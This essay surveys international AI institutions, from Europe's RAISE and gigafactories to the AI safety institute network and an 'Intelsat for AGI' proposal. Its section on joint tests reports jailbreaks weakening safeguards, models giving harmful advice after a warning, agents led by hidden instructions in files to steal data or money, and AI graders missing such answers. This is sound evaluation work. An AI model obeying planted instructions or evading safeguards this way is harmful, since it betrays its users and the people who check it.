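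The security case for national programmes is strongest for building frontier AI. A joint project would have to be open enough for its members to trust each other while still keeping out the world's best spies. A few countries that already share intelligence might manage both, but they would exclude China, the country with the strongest reason to steal what they built.

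## How has Europe tried to combine a common AI institute with national programmes?

European Union members already share a research budget and belong to several joint laboratories, so they should find it easier than most governments to set up a common AI institute. European researchers began campaigning for one around 2018. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), promised a "CERN for AI" while seeking a second term. By November 2026 the EU had a virtual institute with a small budget, a network of 19 AI data centres, and plans for seven much larger ones that still had no builders.

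### A hub or a network

In February 2020 the European Commission complained that no European AI centre was big enough to compete with the world's leading ones, and called for a "lighthouse centre" to attract the best researchers. CLAIRE, a group that wanted a hub for up to 800 visiting researchers, took this as support for its plan. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, preferred a network with sites in several countries, more like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory than CERN. Times Higher Education quoted ELLIS's scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, as saying that people used the label AI for so many different needs that no single organisation could meet them all.

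The two designs overlapped because CLAIRE wanted a Europe-wide network as well as a hub. The disagreement was over whether researchers needed to work in the same place. Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, said that competing with companies like Google sometimes meant getting the right people together. Moretti's patent data give this some support, although the estimated gain was modest.

Governments worried that a hub would undercut their own AI strategies, and CLAIRE's promise to employ no permanent academics there only partly addressed this. Countries would not lose professors to the hub, but they could still end up paying for a centre that brought jobs and companies to a city in another country.

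In April 2024 the Commission's chief scientific advisers proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would give academics the computing power, data and training that large companies already had. According to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024), the group's chair, Nicole Grobert, thought a single building was outdated now that so many people work from home. A Commission official said governments would struggle to agree on one site for something as sensitive as AI.

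Kimmo Koski, the head of Finland's national computing centre, thought expanding existing facilities would be cheaper and better than starting again. Hoos wanted a visible centre with supercomputers used only for AI. He feared that a distributed institute could easily become a "cost-neutral rebranding" of existing projects. He also thought the plan was too narrow, because it concentrated on science and neglected industry and public administration.

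### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, which published it in 2024. It proposed a €30–35 billion CERN for AI, with one site for researchers and one to five for computers. The institution would aim to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, which made it much closer to a frontier AI project than the advisers' institute was.

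*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that half of the institute's research follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that funded early work on the internet. Programme directors would each choose an ambitious problem, quickly assemble teams from universities and companies across Europe, and set deadlines for them. National institutes could join these teams without losing staff, so this half would complement them. For the other half, the institute would employ its own researchers to do work that needed secrecy or close collaboration, and would compete with national institutes for people.

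Member countries would make the final decisions through a joint board, advised by two independent groups of experts. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted the founders to include trusted countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They recommended making the institute a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body in which the Commission shares costs and control with partners. The EU already had one for supercomputers.

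### What RAISE is

The Commission chose a distributed design for RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, and began a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. At the Dublin summit in October 2026, which Breizh-Info described as RAISE's launch, the Commission opened the RAISE Hub, a website for finding data, computing power and expertise.

The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual European institute" that will pool resources from member countries and companies. It covers both the use of AI in science and research on AI itself, and has no building of its own. In Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), a Commission official described its job as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

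| Plan | Form | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | Central hub with a network around it | €100 billion over six years, requested with a robotics association |
| Chief scientific advisers | Distributed institute | No figure |
| Centre for Future Generations | Central hub with outside programmes | €30–35 billion over three years |
| RAISE pilot | Virtual institute | €107 million in grants, plus €600 million for computing time |

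The Centre for Future Generations wanted about 300 times as much money as the RAISE pilot has for grants. Its calls include €30 million for AI models in fields such as materials science and climate research, and €32 million for automating laboratories. Both the grants and the €600 million come from Horizon Europe, so RAISE partly replaces other EU research. The €600 million alone is nearly 5% of Horizon Europe's annual spending.

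The plan for RAISE's work on AI itself looks a lot like what ELLIS wanted. The European Commission's call for proposals, *Apply AI*, requires leading research institutes to form a consortium that works as a distributed "European AI Institute". They will agree on a research agenda for the next five years, run joint projects and share the supervision of doctoral students. Each institute keeps its own staff and buildings, and the EU pays for what they do together.

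This should make the national institutes more valuable, because their researchers will have better partners. But every member has to prove that it is already excellent and has a significant number of AI research teams, which favours countries that have invested heavily. The Commission has tried to reduce this advantage by requiring the consortium to invite other laboratories and individual experts to collaborate during its first year.

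In June 2026 RAISE was still a pilot, and the Commission was looking for scientists to join its advisory board, according to *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The RAISE website now has a discussion forum, working groups and a register of good practices. *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026) describes one entry in the register, a service that lets scientists analyse images with AI without powerful computers of their own. *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind and several other organisations have promised help in kind, which can include computing capacity and access to models.

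Most of the new research has probably not started. Science|Business warned in 2025 that scientists might not receive money from the main calls until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that researchers had designed some current Horizon projects before ChatGPT existed and had little freedom to change them. This slowness and inflexibility is a serious weakness in a fast-moving field, and a national funder with simpler rules could easily fund work on a new question first.

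### Is RAISE an institution?

RAISE only partly counts as an international research institution. Member countries pay for it through the EU budget, but the Commission runs it, and national governments coordinate with it through a separate forum. It has a small secretariat and no laboratory. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure" at its launch.

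For now, RAISE is mainly a label for coordinated programmes, as Hoos feared, although the joint doctorates and shared research agenda would go beyond rebranding. It poses little threat to national programmes because it is too small to hire many of their researchers or convince a minister that a national laboratory is no longer necessary.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* recommends making RAISE a real institution, with a central research hub, independence from the Commission and salaries high enough to attract leading researchers. The Centre expects the hub to complement existing European laboratories by making better use of them. That could be true of the research, but a hub with high salaries would also recruit from those laboratories. Europe will probably have to choose between a weak RAISE and one that partly displaces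 existing laboratories.

CERN's own AI project shows some of what an established institution can do. On the day the RAISE Hub opened, CERN announced a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that builds large AI models. They plan to train a "Large Physics Model" on billions of simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists currently use a chain of specialised programs to work out which particles a collision produced. A single model might do all of this, flag unexpected signals and help physicists evaluate new detector designs.

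CERN already had the data, the users and the legal standing to make such an agreement, so it didn't need to wait for a new European institute. RAISE's task is harder because it covers many sciences with no shared laboratory or data store.

Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said CERN and Mistral wanted AI that could serve the whole physics community. If they share the model, a university group in Portugal could adapt it without paying to train its own. That would complement the group's research while replacing some of the software it now writes. The benefit would be smaller if only CERN and Mistral could retrain the model, and a statement of intent doesn't establish who will be able to.

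### Who pays for the AI Factories?

EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, may be Europe's closest thing to a joint AI institution. The EU and the participating countries share the cost of its machines, with the EU typically paying up to half. The EU gives out its share of the computing time to users across Europe, and the host country and any partners control the rest. EuroHPC's AI Factories are centres built around these machines, where companies and scientists can get computing time and expert help.

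This arrangement spreads the machines around, but not evenly. The International Center for Future Generations counted the AI chips in EuroHPC's supercomputers in 2024.

| Supercomputer | Host country | AI chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Italy | 13,824 | 44% |
| LUMI | Finland | 11,912 | 38% |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 | 14% |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | 800 | 3% |
| Karolina | Czech Republic | 572 | 2% |
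| Deucalion | Portugal | 132 | Under 1% |

Three countries had 95% of the chips. But the chips differ in quality, and Germany has since opened a larger machine than any of these. The figures also show where the chips are, not who uses them. For example, a Greek scientist can apply for the EU's share of time on LUMI, which several countries helped to pay for.

Spreading the machines out does little harm to most scientists but is a serious problem for frontier AI. The International Center for Future Generations estimated that, because the EU divided its money between sites, no single machine could have more than about 5,000 of the newest chips. Elon Musk's xAI had just started using a cluster of 100,000 chips. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore consider the AI Factories useful for start-ups and academics but too small and scattered for building frontier models.

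### The gigafactories

The EU is trying to solve the problem of scale with AI gigafactories, data centres that each have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven of them. According to *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), each would be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. The Commission hopes that €10 billion of public money will attract another €20 billion from private investors.

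The €10 billion includes matching funds from member countries, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. If the EU and national governments each paid half, every site would need about €700 million in national money. That would cost about €8 per person in Germany and €500 per person in Estonia, so Estonia could afford to take part only as one of several partners.

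Companies would run the gigafactories largely as businesses. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the Commission's requirement for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Public and private users from the participating countries would have access. The Centre for Future Generations expected the EU to control only a share of computing time proportional to the public money, and wanted RAISE to be the main user of that share.

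RAISE's €600 million is 2% of the planned €30 billion. If it bought 2% of the computing time, scientists would have the equivalent of 14,000 chips, about as many as Leonardo had in 2024, but much newer. That would be very useful for science but far too little to train a frontier model. The companies using the rest might train one. If they did, a public programme would have helped pay for private frontier AI without giving governments much control over it.

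None of this is certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money committed at only about €1 billion. The Commission then received no bids and extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In mid-November five firms, including Nokia and Telia, announced that they would bid together for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The Commission wanted the gigafactories running by mid-2028, which now looks optimistic.

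In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute between member countries over the EU's 2028–2034 budget, particularly over how much to spend on competitiveness. The Commission also wants to use that budget to expand RAISE and fund a "moonshot" project on AI beyond today's language models. Both of Europe's main joint AI efforts therefore depend on the same negotiations.

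Matching may be worsening the delay. A company will hesitate to invest around €3 billion in a site until it knows how much public money to expect. A government can't easily promise its half before it knows the EU's, and the EU can't promise much before governments agree on the budget. Milgrom and Roberts warned that complements can get stuck with each side waiting for the other.

### Does matching help countries that can't pay?

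Matching rules can make national and EU money complementary, because a government that spends €1 gets €2 worth of computing equipment. Whether the government spends more as a result depends on what it would have spent without EU money.

Suppose a computing centre costs 100 and the EU offers to pay half.

| Country | Value of a centre to the country | Most it can spend | Without EU money | With EU money |
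|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 120 | 150 | Pays 100 and builds | Pays 50 and builds |
| Hesitant | 70 | 150 | Builds nothing | Pays 50 and builds |
| Poor | 70 | 30 | Builds nothing | Builds nothing |

In the keen country, the EU's 50 replaces 50 that the government would have spent anyway. In the hesitant country, EU money complements national money, because the government spends its 50 only if the EU does too. The poor country would benefit as much from a centre as the hesitant one, but it gets nothing, and its taxpayers still contribute to the EU budget that helps the other two. The three governments spend a total of 100 with or without the EU, so the EU's own 100 pays for one extra centre.

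So matching favours governments that can already pay, and some of the money goes to governments that didn't need it. It also gives richer governments more influence over where the machines go, since even a scientifically strong site needs a government that can afford its half. The hesitant country may also take its 50 from university research, as Britain took the money for CERN's accelerator from its own physicists. That would leave fewer people to use the new computer.

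The EU could pay more than half of the cost in poorer countries, but the governments that contribute most to its budget might object. Sharing a site is easier, as the countries behind LUMI have done and the Nordic-Baltic bidders hope to do. The cheapest remedy is to reserve some of the EU's computing time for scientists in countries that have no large machine. Those scientists would still need colleagues who know how to use it, so part of the money would have to go on training and salaries there.

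## Can national AI safety institutes do together what a single institution would?

The international network of AI safety institutes has no common budget, so it has not had to wait for governments to agree on one, while Europe's gigafactories are still waiting. Its founders agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate. Within six months, some of their institutes had tested a model together and the whole group had met in San Francisco. By comparison, CERN was founded more than four years after Louis de Broglie proposed it.

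### Ten members and what they kept

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had also signed the Seoul statement, but according to CSIS, the American government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. The statement's aims included "complementarity and interoperability" between the institutes, so the founders wanted to add to national work.

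In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks of advanced AI, common ways of testing it, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and help for countries at every level of development to take part. The members promised very little beyond that, saying they would act "in line with our mandates" and share test results "as appropriate". Each institute therefore keeps its own staff, money and agreements with companies, and decides for itself what to tell the others.

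They kept their research money separate too. A fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, lists separate pledges by governments and foundations totalling more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. Another $3.8 million was to come from the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration shut down in 2025, so some of it may never have arrived.

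In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a way to help the science of measurement keep up with AI, and argued that trust in AI would encourage people to use it. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes already had. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its joint tests had mostly been studies of how to test.

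Britain also became the network's coordinator, after the United States had served as its first chair. The coordinator organises the work and leads the drafting of guidance, but the other institutes still answer to their own governments.

### Three joint tests

| Published | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | 14 in one test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
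| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against harmful requests, and hacking (Mistral only) | 10 for safeguards | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | AI agents, which plan and use software tools | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The institutes wanted to compare their methods, so the first exercise used old public tests that had become too easy for good models. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9%, Britain's at 94.8% and America's at 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed these differences,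 Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

Replication was useful here because a single institution that ran the test once might have published 89.9% and never found the mistake. It could have asked two of its own teams to check each other's work, but they would probably have shared more code and habits than teams in Singapore and Washington.

The reading test produced a larger gap, which correcting errors could not close because both results were correct. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The British team gave basic instructions and got 73.3. The American score was closer to the best the model could do. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, and governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80, the model would have been restricted in Washington but not in London.

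In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models' safeguards worked outside English. Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

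A third AI model also graded the answers, and the reviewers disagreed with it in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Often a model began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the AI grader detected only the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to test his DNA. The AI grader accepted an answer that explained what the test would need and advised the user to check the law, but the human reviewer rejected it.

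Noticing some problems required knowledge of a particular place. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone illegally copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that this made no sense in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. The Canadian reviewer of the Farsi answers found that the grader objected to a ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but not to the same story about a man called Caleb.

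Britain led the hacking tests in the same exercise. Within three months of its first exercise, the network had learned to agree on the software and instructions beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster.

The third exercise tested AI agents on 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden instructions to steal data or money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

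The second model's 77% failure rate includes more than harmful actions, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. Many of the agents weren't very competent, so the pass rate mixes safety problems with competence problems, which need different solutions. AI graders did worse here than in the second exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

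In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time to see how each affected two models' success. Most changes made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, lowered one model's success but not the other's. South Korea had found no clear effect of temperature on safety in the fraud and leak tests, so a result from one kind of test may not carry over to another.

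The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Stronger models might have worked around many of these faults, but an institute that didn't read the transcripts could have concluded that a model was safer than it was.

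Institutes with little money could test models with fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The models gained almost nothing from more than 1 million tokens per attempt, and running ten attempts instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty. Allowing five attempts of 1 million tokens instead of ten of 2.5 million would cut an institute's maximum token use by 80%. The institute would have to check whether this still worked with more capable models, which may make better use of a large allowance.

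### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Evaluators should also state whether they measured a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, read transcripts to look for faults, estimate their uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. Much of this follows directly from problems in the joint tests.

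The members hadn't settled whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much to reveal about a test that others could misuse. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report form should be, and didn't yet know how best to test a complete AI product instead of the model inside it.

The network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, published its first full guidance document in July (NAAIMES, 2026). It is for the outside evaluators that businesses and governments rely on. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's advice on choosing tests, keeping results comparable, getting a model's best performance and finding errors. The members plan to work on guidance for agents next.

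Three institutes have also published their own answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would hold back details that could help someone build a weapon. France's suggests starting with cheap tests and doing more only if the result could change a decision. Singapore's explains how to build realistic tests of complete products. No institute has to follow another's advice.

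Agreed methods make each national institute's results more useful to the others, so this part of the network's work complements national testing. A single institution could also have done this work, though perhaps with less practical experience of different languages. But the guidance covers how to measure risk, so governments still have to decide how much risk is too much and what to do about a model that exceeds that level.

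### Where the network falls short

The institutes have contributed unequally to the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own system and wrote the guide for scoring them. AI graders tended to be least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the grading.

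Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some work, and that Canada, a rich country, may have chosen to concentrate on languages. They argue that Kenya lacks control as well as resources, because it can't repeat or continue the tests unless somebody else runs them. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but they found no public record that it has its own computing equipment.

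A single institution might hire Kenyan researchers and give them excellent equipment, but if they worked in Geneva, Kenya's government would still depend on a foreign body to test AI systems. The institution would help more if it gave national teams their own access to its computers.

Access to models is probably the network's most serious weakness. Most of the models in the joint tests had public weights, so the institutes didn't need permission to study them. None of the three reports describes a joint test of an unreleased model. The British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, but they did so as a pair rather than through the network.

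Companies decide which institutes to give access to. According to CSIS, the head of the American institute said in 2024 that all the leading developers had promised to work with it, but a promise to the American institute doesn't give Kenya's or South Korea's any access. Several companies have since agreed to let outside evaluators examine their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. A single institution could at least negotiate for all its members at once, as Jones suggested.

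A change of government can also change what a member does. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the United States took no part in the exercise published the next month, though the reason isn't clear. The United States has not left the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the points of agreement on the American government's website.

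A change of government can hurt an international body too. The IPCC lost American funding this way, but its other members could make up the difference. If a national institute leaves the network, the others lose its staff, equipment and access to companies as well as its money, and they can't easily buy replacements.

Losing an institute matters more if the institutes specialise. Suppose ten institutes each cover one kind of risk, and each has a 10% chance of dropping out over the next few years. The chance that at least one risk is left with nobody studying it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the institutes instead form five pairs, and both members of a pair study the same two risks, a risk is neglected only when both drop out. The chance that this happens to at least one pair is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, but each institute has to cover twice as many risks.

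The network completed three joint exercises in about eight months and then published no more, as far as Adan and colleagues could find by October 2026. Its members have been writing guidance instead, and some have worked together in smaller groups. For example, South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). A permanent institution would be less likely to let its main activity lapse for over a year, because its staff and budget would exist for that purpose.

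Still, the network has done a lot for very little money. It needed no treaty, site or new laboratory, and its members published their translated prompts for anyone to use. But it takes up the time of a few government experts, who also have to cover AI work at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere. The network looks like a reasonable replacement for a single institution for developing methods and testing public models in many languages, but it is a poor one where the work needs guaranteed access to unreleased models or several years of steady funding.

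### Tiers, a secretariat and a shared fund

Before the network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* as more a gathering than an organisation, and proposed a firmer structure. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to everything the network shared. Countries just starting to work on AI safety would be associates, with access to some of it. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers and join particular projects.

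The tiers were partly a way to involve China without giving it full access. Chinese universities or individual scientists could join as associates or observers, even if the United States refused to admit their government. That would suit safer joint research, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. But countries in the lower tiers might end up supplying translations and test questions while the core members kept control, much as in Kenya's case.

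A small secretariat would keep the work going between meetings. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested permanent seats for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and temporary ones for others. *Safer together*, an essay drawing on work by the think tank The Future Society, compares three ways to host a secretariat. Moving it between countries would spread influence among them, but its priorities might keep changing. Keeping it in a single country would make it more stable, but it might favour its host. Hosting it at the UN or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could give it more legitimacy and a way to share the costs, but might make it too slow for AI.

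Britain's role as coordinator is closest to a secretariat based in a single country, although it may not be permanent. Britain was a practical choice because its institute has taken part in everything the network has done. Two permanent seats would have given the United States a lot of influence just before its priorities changed.

Joint funding would probably make the most difference. If each of the ten members paid $500,000 a year, the network would have $5 million a year, which could pay for a secretariat and for computing time for members that have none, though not for a laboratory. The members could also adopt the conditions that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend, under which every institute would lead part of a joint test, run models itself and keep the right to use the data and tools afterwards.

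*Safer together* also suggests that institutes could recognise each other's tests, so a company wouldn't have to repeat them in ten countries. This would save money, but the first joint exercise shows why it would be risky without common methods. Even with common methods, the members should repeat some tests, or they will stop finding mistakes like the one in the maths scores.

### Panels that review the research

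An assessment panel needs even less from governments than the network does. The main one for AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it (International AI Safety Report, 2025). The panel found that one report a year was too slow, so it began publishing shorter updates in between.

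The United Nations General Assembly created a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Each year they are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for governments to discuss at a separate UN meeting. All UN members can take part, including the many countries with no AI safety institute. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

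Neither panel carries out experiments, so both depend on universities, companies and national institutes for their evidence. They are the clearest examples of international bodies that complement national research. Suppose a good study of an AI risk reaches only 3 governments on its own but 30 if a panel includes it in a report. If national programmes produced 10 such studies, the panel would add 270 cases of a government learning something useful. It would add 540 if they produced 20, and none if they produced none. Because each new study would reach ten times as many governments, the panel would also give governments a reason to pay for more.

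This holds only if the new studies add useful findings. Ten more papers on a question scientists have already settled would give the panel more to review but little new to report.

Panels do replace one kind of national work. A government that employs people to survey AI research could cut some of those jobs and read the panel's report instead, though it would still need a few experts to judge how the findings apply at home. The two panels may also partly replace each other, since they review many of the same papers and need authors from the same small group of specialists. Some overlap is useful as a check, particularly if governments suspect one panel of political bias.

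A panel can't discover a risk that nobody has studied, and it may be misled about risks that have been studied. If companies publish eight tests that their models passed and leave out two that they failed, a panel that relies on published work will see a perfect record. Governments also keep some results secret, especially about weapons and hacking. Panel members could ask to see this evidence in confidence, but they would then be asking readers to trust conclusions that outside scientists couldn't check.

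A panel also can't easily tell whether a published result is correct. Its experts can criticise a study's methods or notice that two studies disagree. But if they had read only Singapore's first maths score of 89.9%, they would have had no reason to doubt it. The institutes found the mistake because three of them had run the same test and could examine each other's code. To check such a result, a panel would have to ask a national institute to rerun the test, or hire staff and buy computing time to do it itself.

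## Could national programmes continue beside a joint project to build advanced AI?

A joint project to build the most advanced AI could operate without competing national programmes, and several supporters of such a project want governments to stop building frontier AI outside it. An assessment panel, by contrast, needs research from national teams to review, so its founders want those teams to continue.

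One argument against running national programmes beside a joint project is that a second builder makes the first one hurry. If the joint project is a year ahead, it can stop for up to a year to deal with a safety problem. If one of its members runs a national programme only three months behind, the project can stop for three months at most before it loses the lead. A stronger national programme therefore makes the joint project less valuable, so the two are substitutes. This doesn't apply to safety research, because a second team studying the same flaw gives the first no reason to rush.

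### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out an unusually specific plan called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and with Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members.

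The United States would own 52% of the project and have 52% of the votes. The eight other founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but not vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its goals and loyalties, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

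The rule about founders may matter more than the rule about votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68%, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The other countries could never pass anything without the United States. But with nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four could block it.

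Under the Forethought plan, members would agree to ban frontier training outside the joint project, but the accompanying draft treaty would allow some of it under licence. A member could train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (FLOP) if the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate much of AI research. A national programme might therefore continue to build large models under these conditions.

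Countries outside the project would have to accept the same limit. In return they would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all AI-related trade with countries that refused.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that at least six founders would have to agree to unlock them.

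MacAskill presents all this as a best guess. The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished research that the group doesn't plan to continue. MacAskill has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to make AI safe.

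### His comparison with the alternatives

MacAskill compares an international project led by democracies with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Drawbacks of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate and is more likely to share benefits; may have a larger lead, allowing pauses and reducing pressure to build dangerous weapons | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors catch up or cause serious mistakes; more participants, which makes secrets harder to keep |
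| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, which reduces racing and leaves more time for safety; may have better security | More concentrated power, which someone could abuse; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and less risk that the Security Council's members block it | Less legitimacy; a smaller chance that China joins, and so a greater danger of a race or a war |

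He tentatively prefers the international project to all three. His case is stronger against a US-only project than against regulated companies, because a US-only project would also concentrate power, with fewer outside checks. Compared with regulated companies, the international project's monopoly is both its main advantage and its main danger. Hadshar and Davidson weighed the same two effects for a Western project and leaned against it.

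The United Nations project would be the widest monopoly of the four, since it could in principle cover every country. Governments have considered something similar for nuclear technology. Belfield notes that President Eisenhower first suggested an international bank that would hold nuclear material itself. That proposal became the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects national programmes instead of replacing them.

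### What Intelsat was

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose not to because the government wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in poorer countries. The government also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

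The US Congress created a company called COMSAT in 1962 to work with other countries on a global satellite system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed a temporary agreement setting up Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first went up in April 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited region.

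The United States agreed to negotiate a permanent treaty later, when it expected to have less bargaining power. The table compares the two sets of rules with MacAskill's.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
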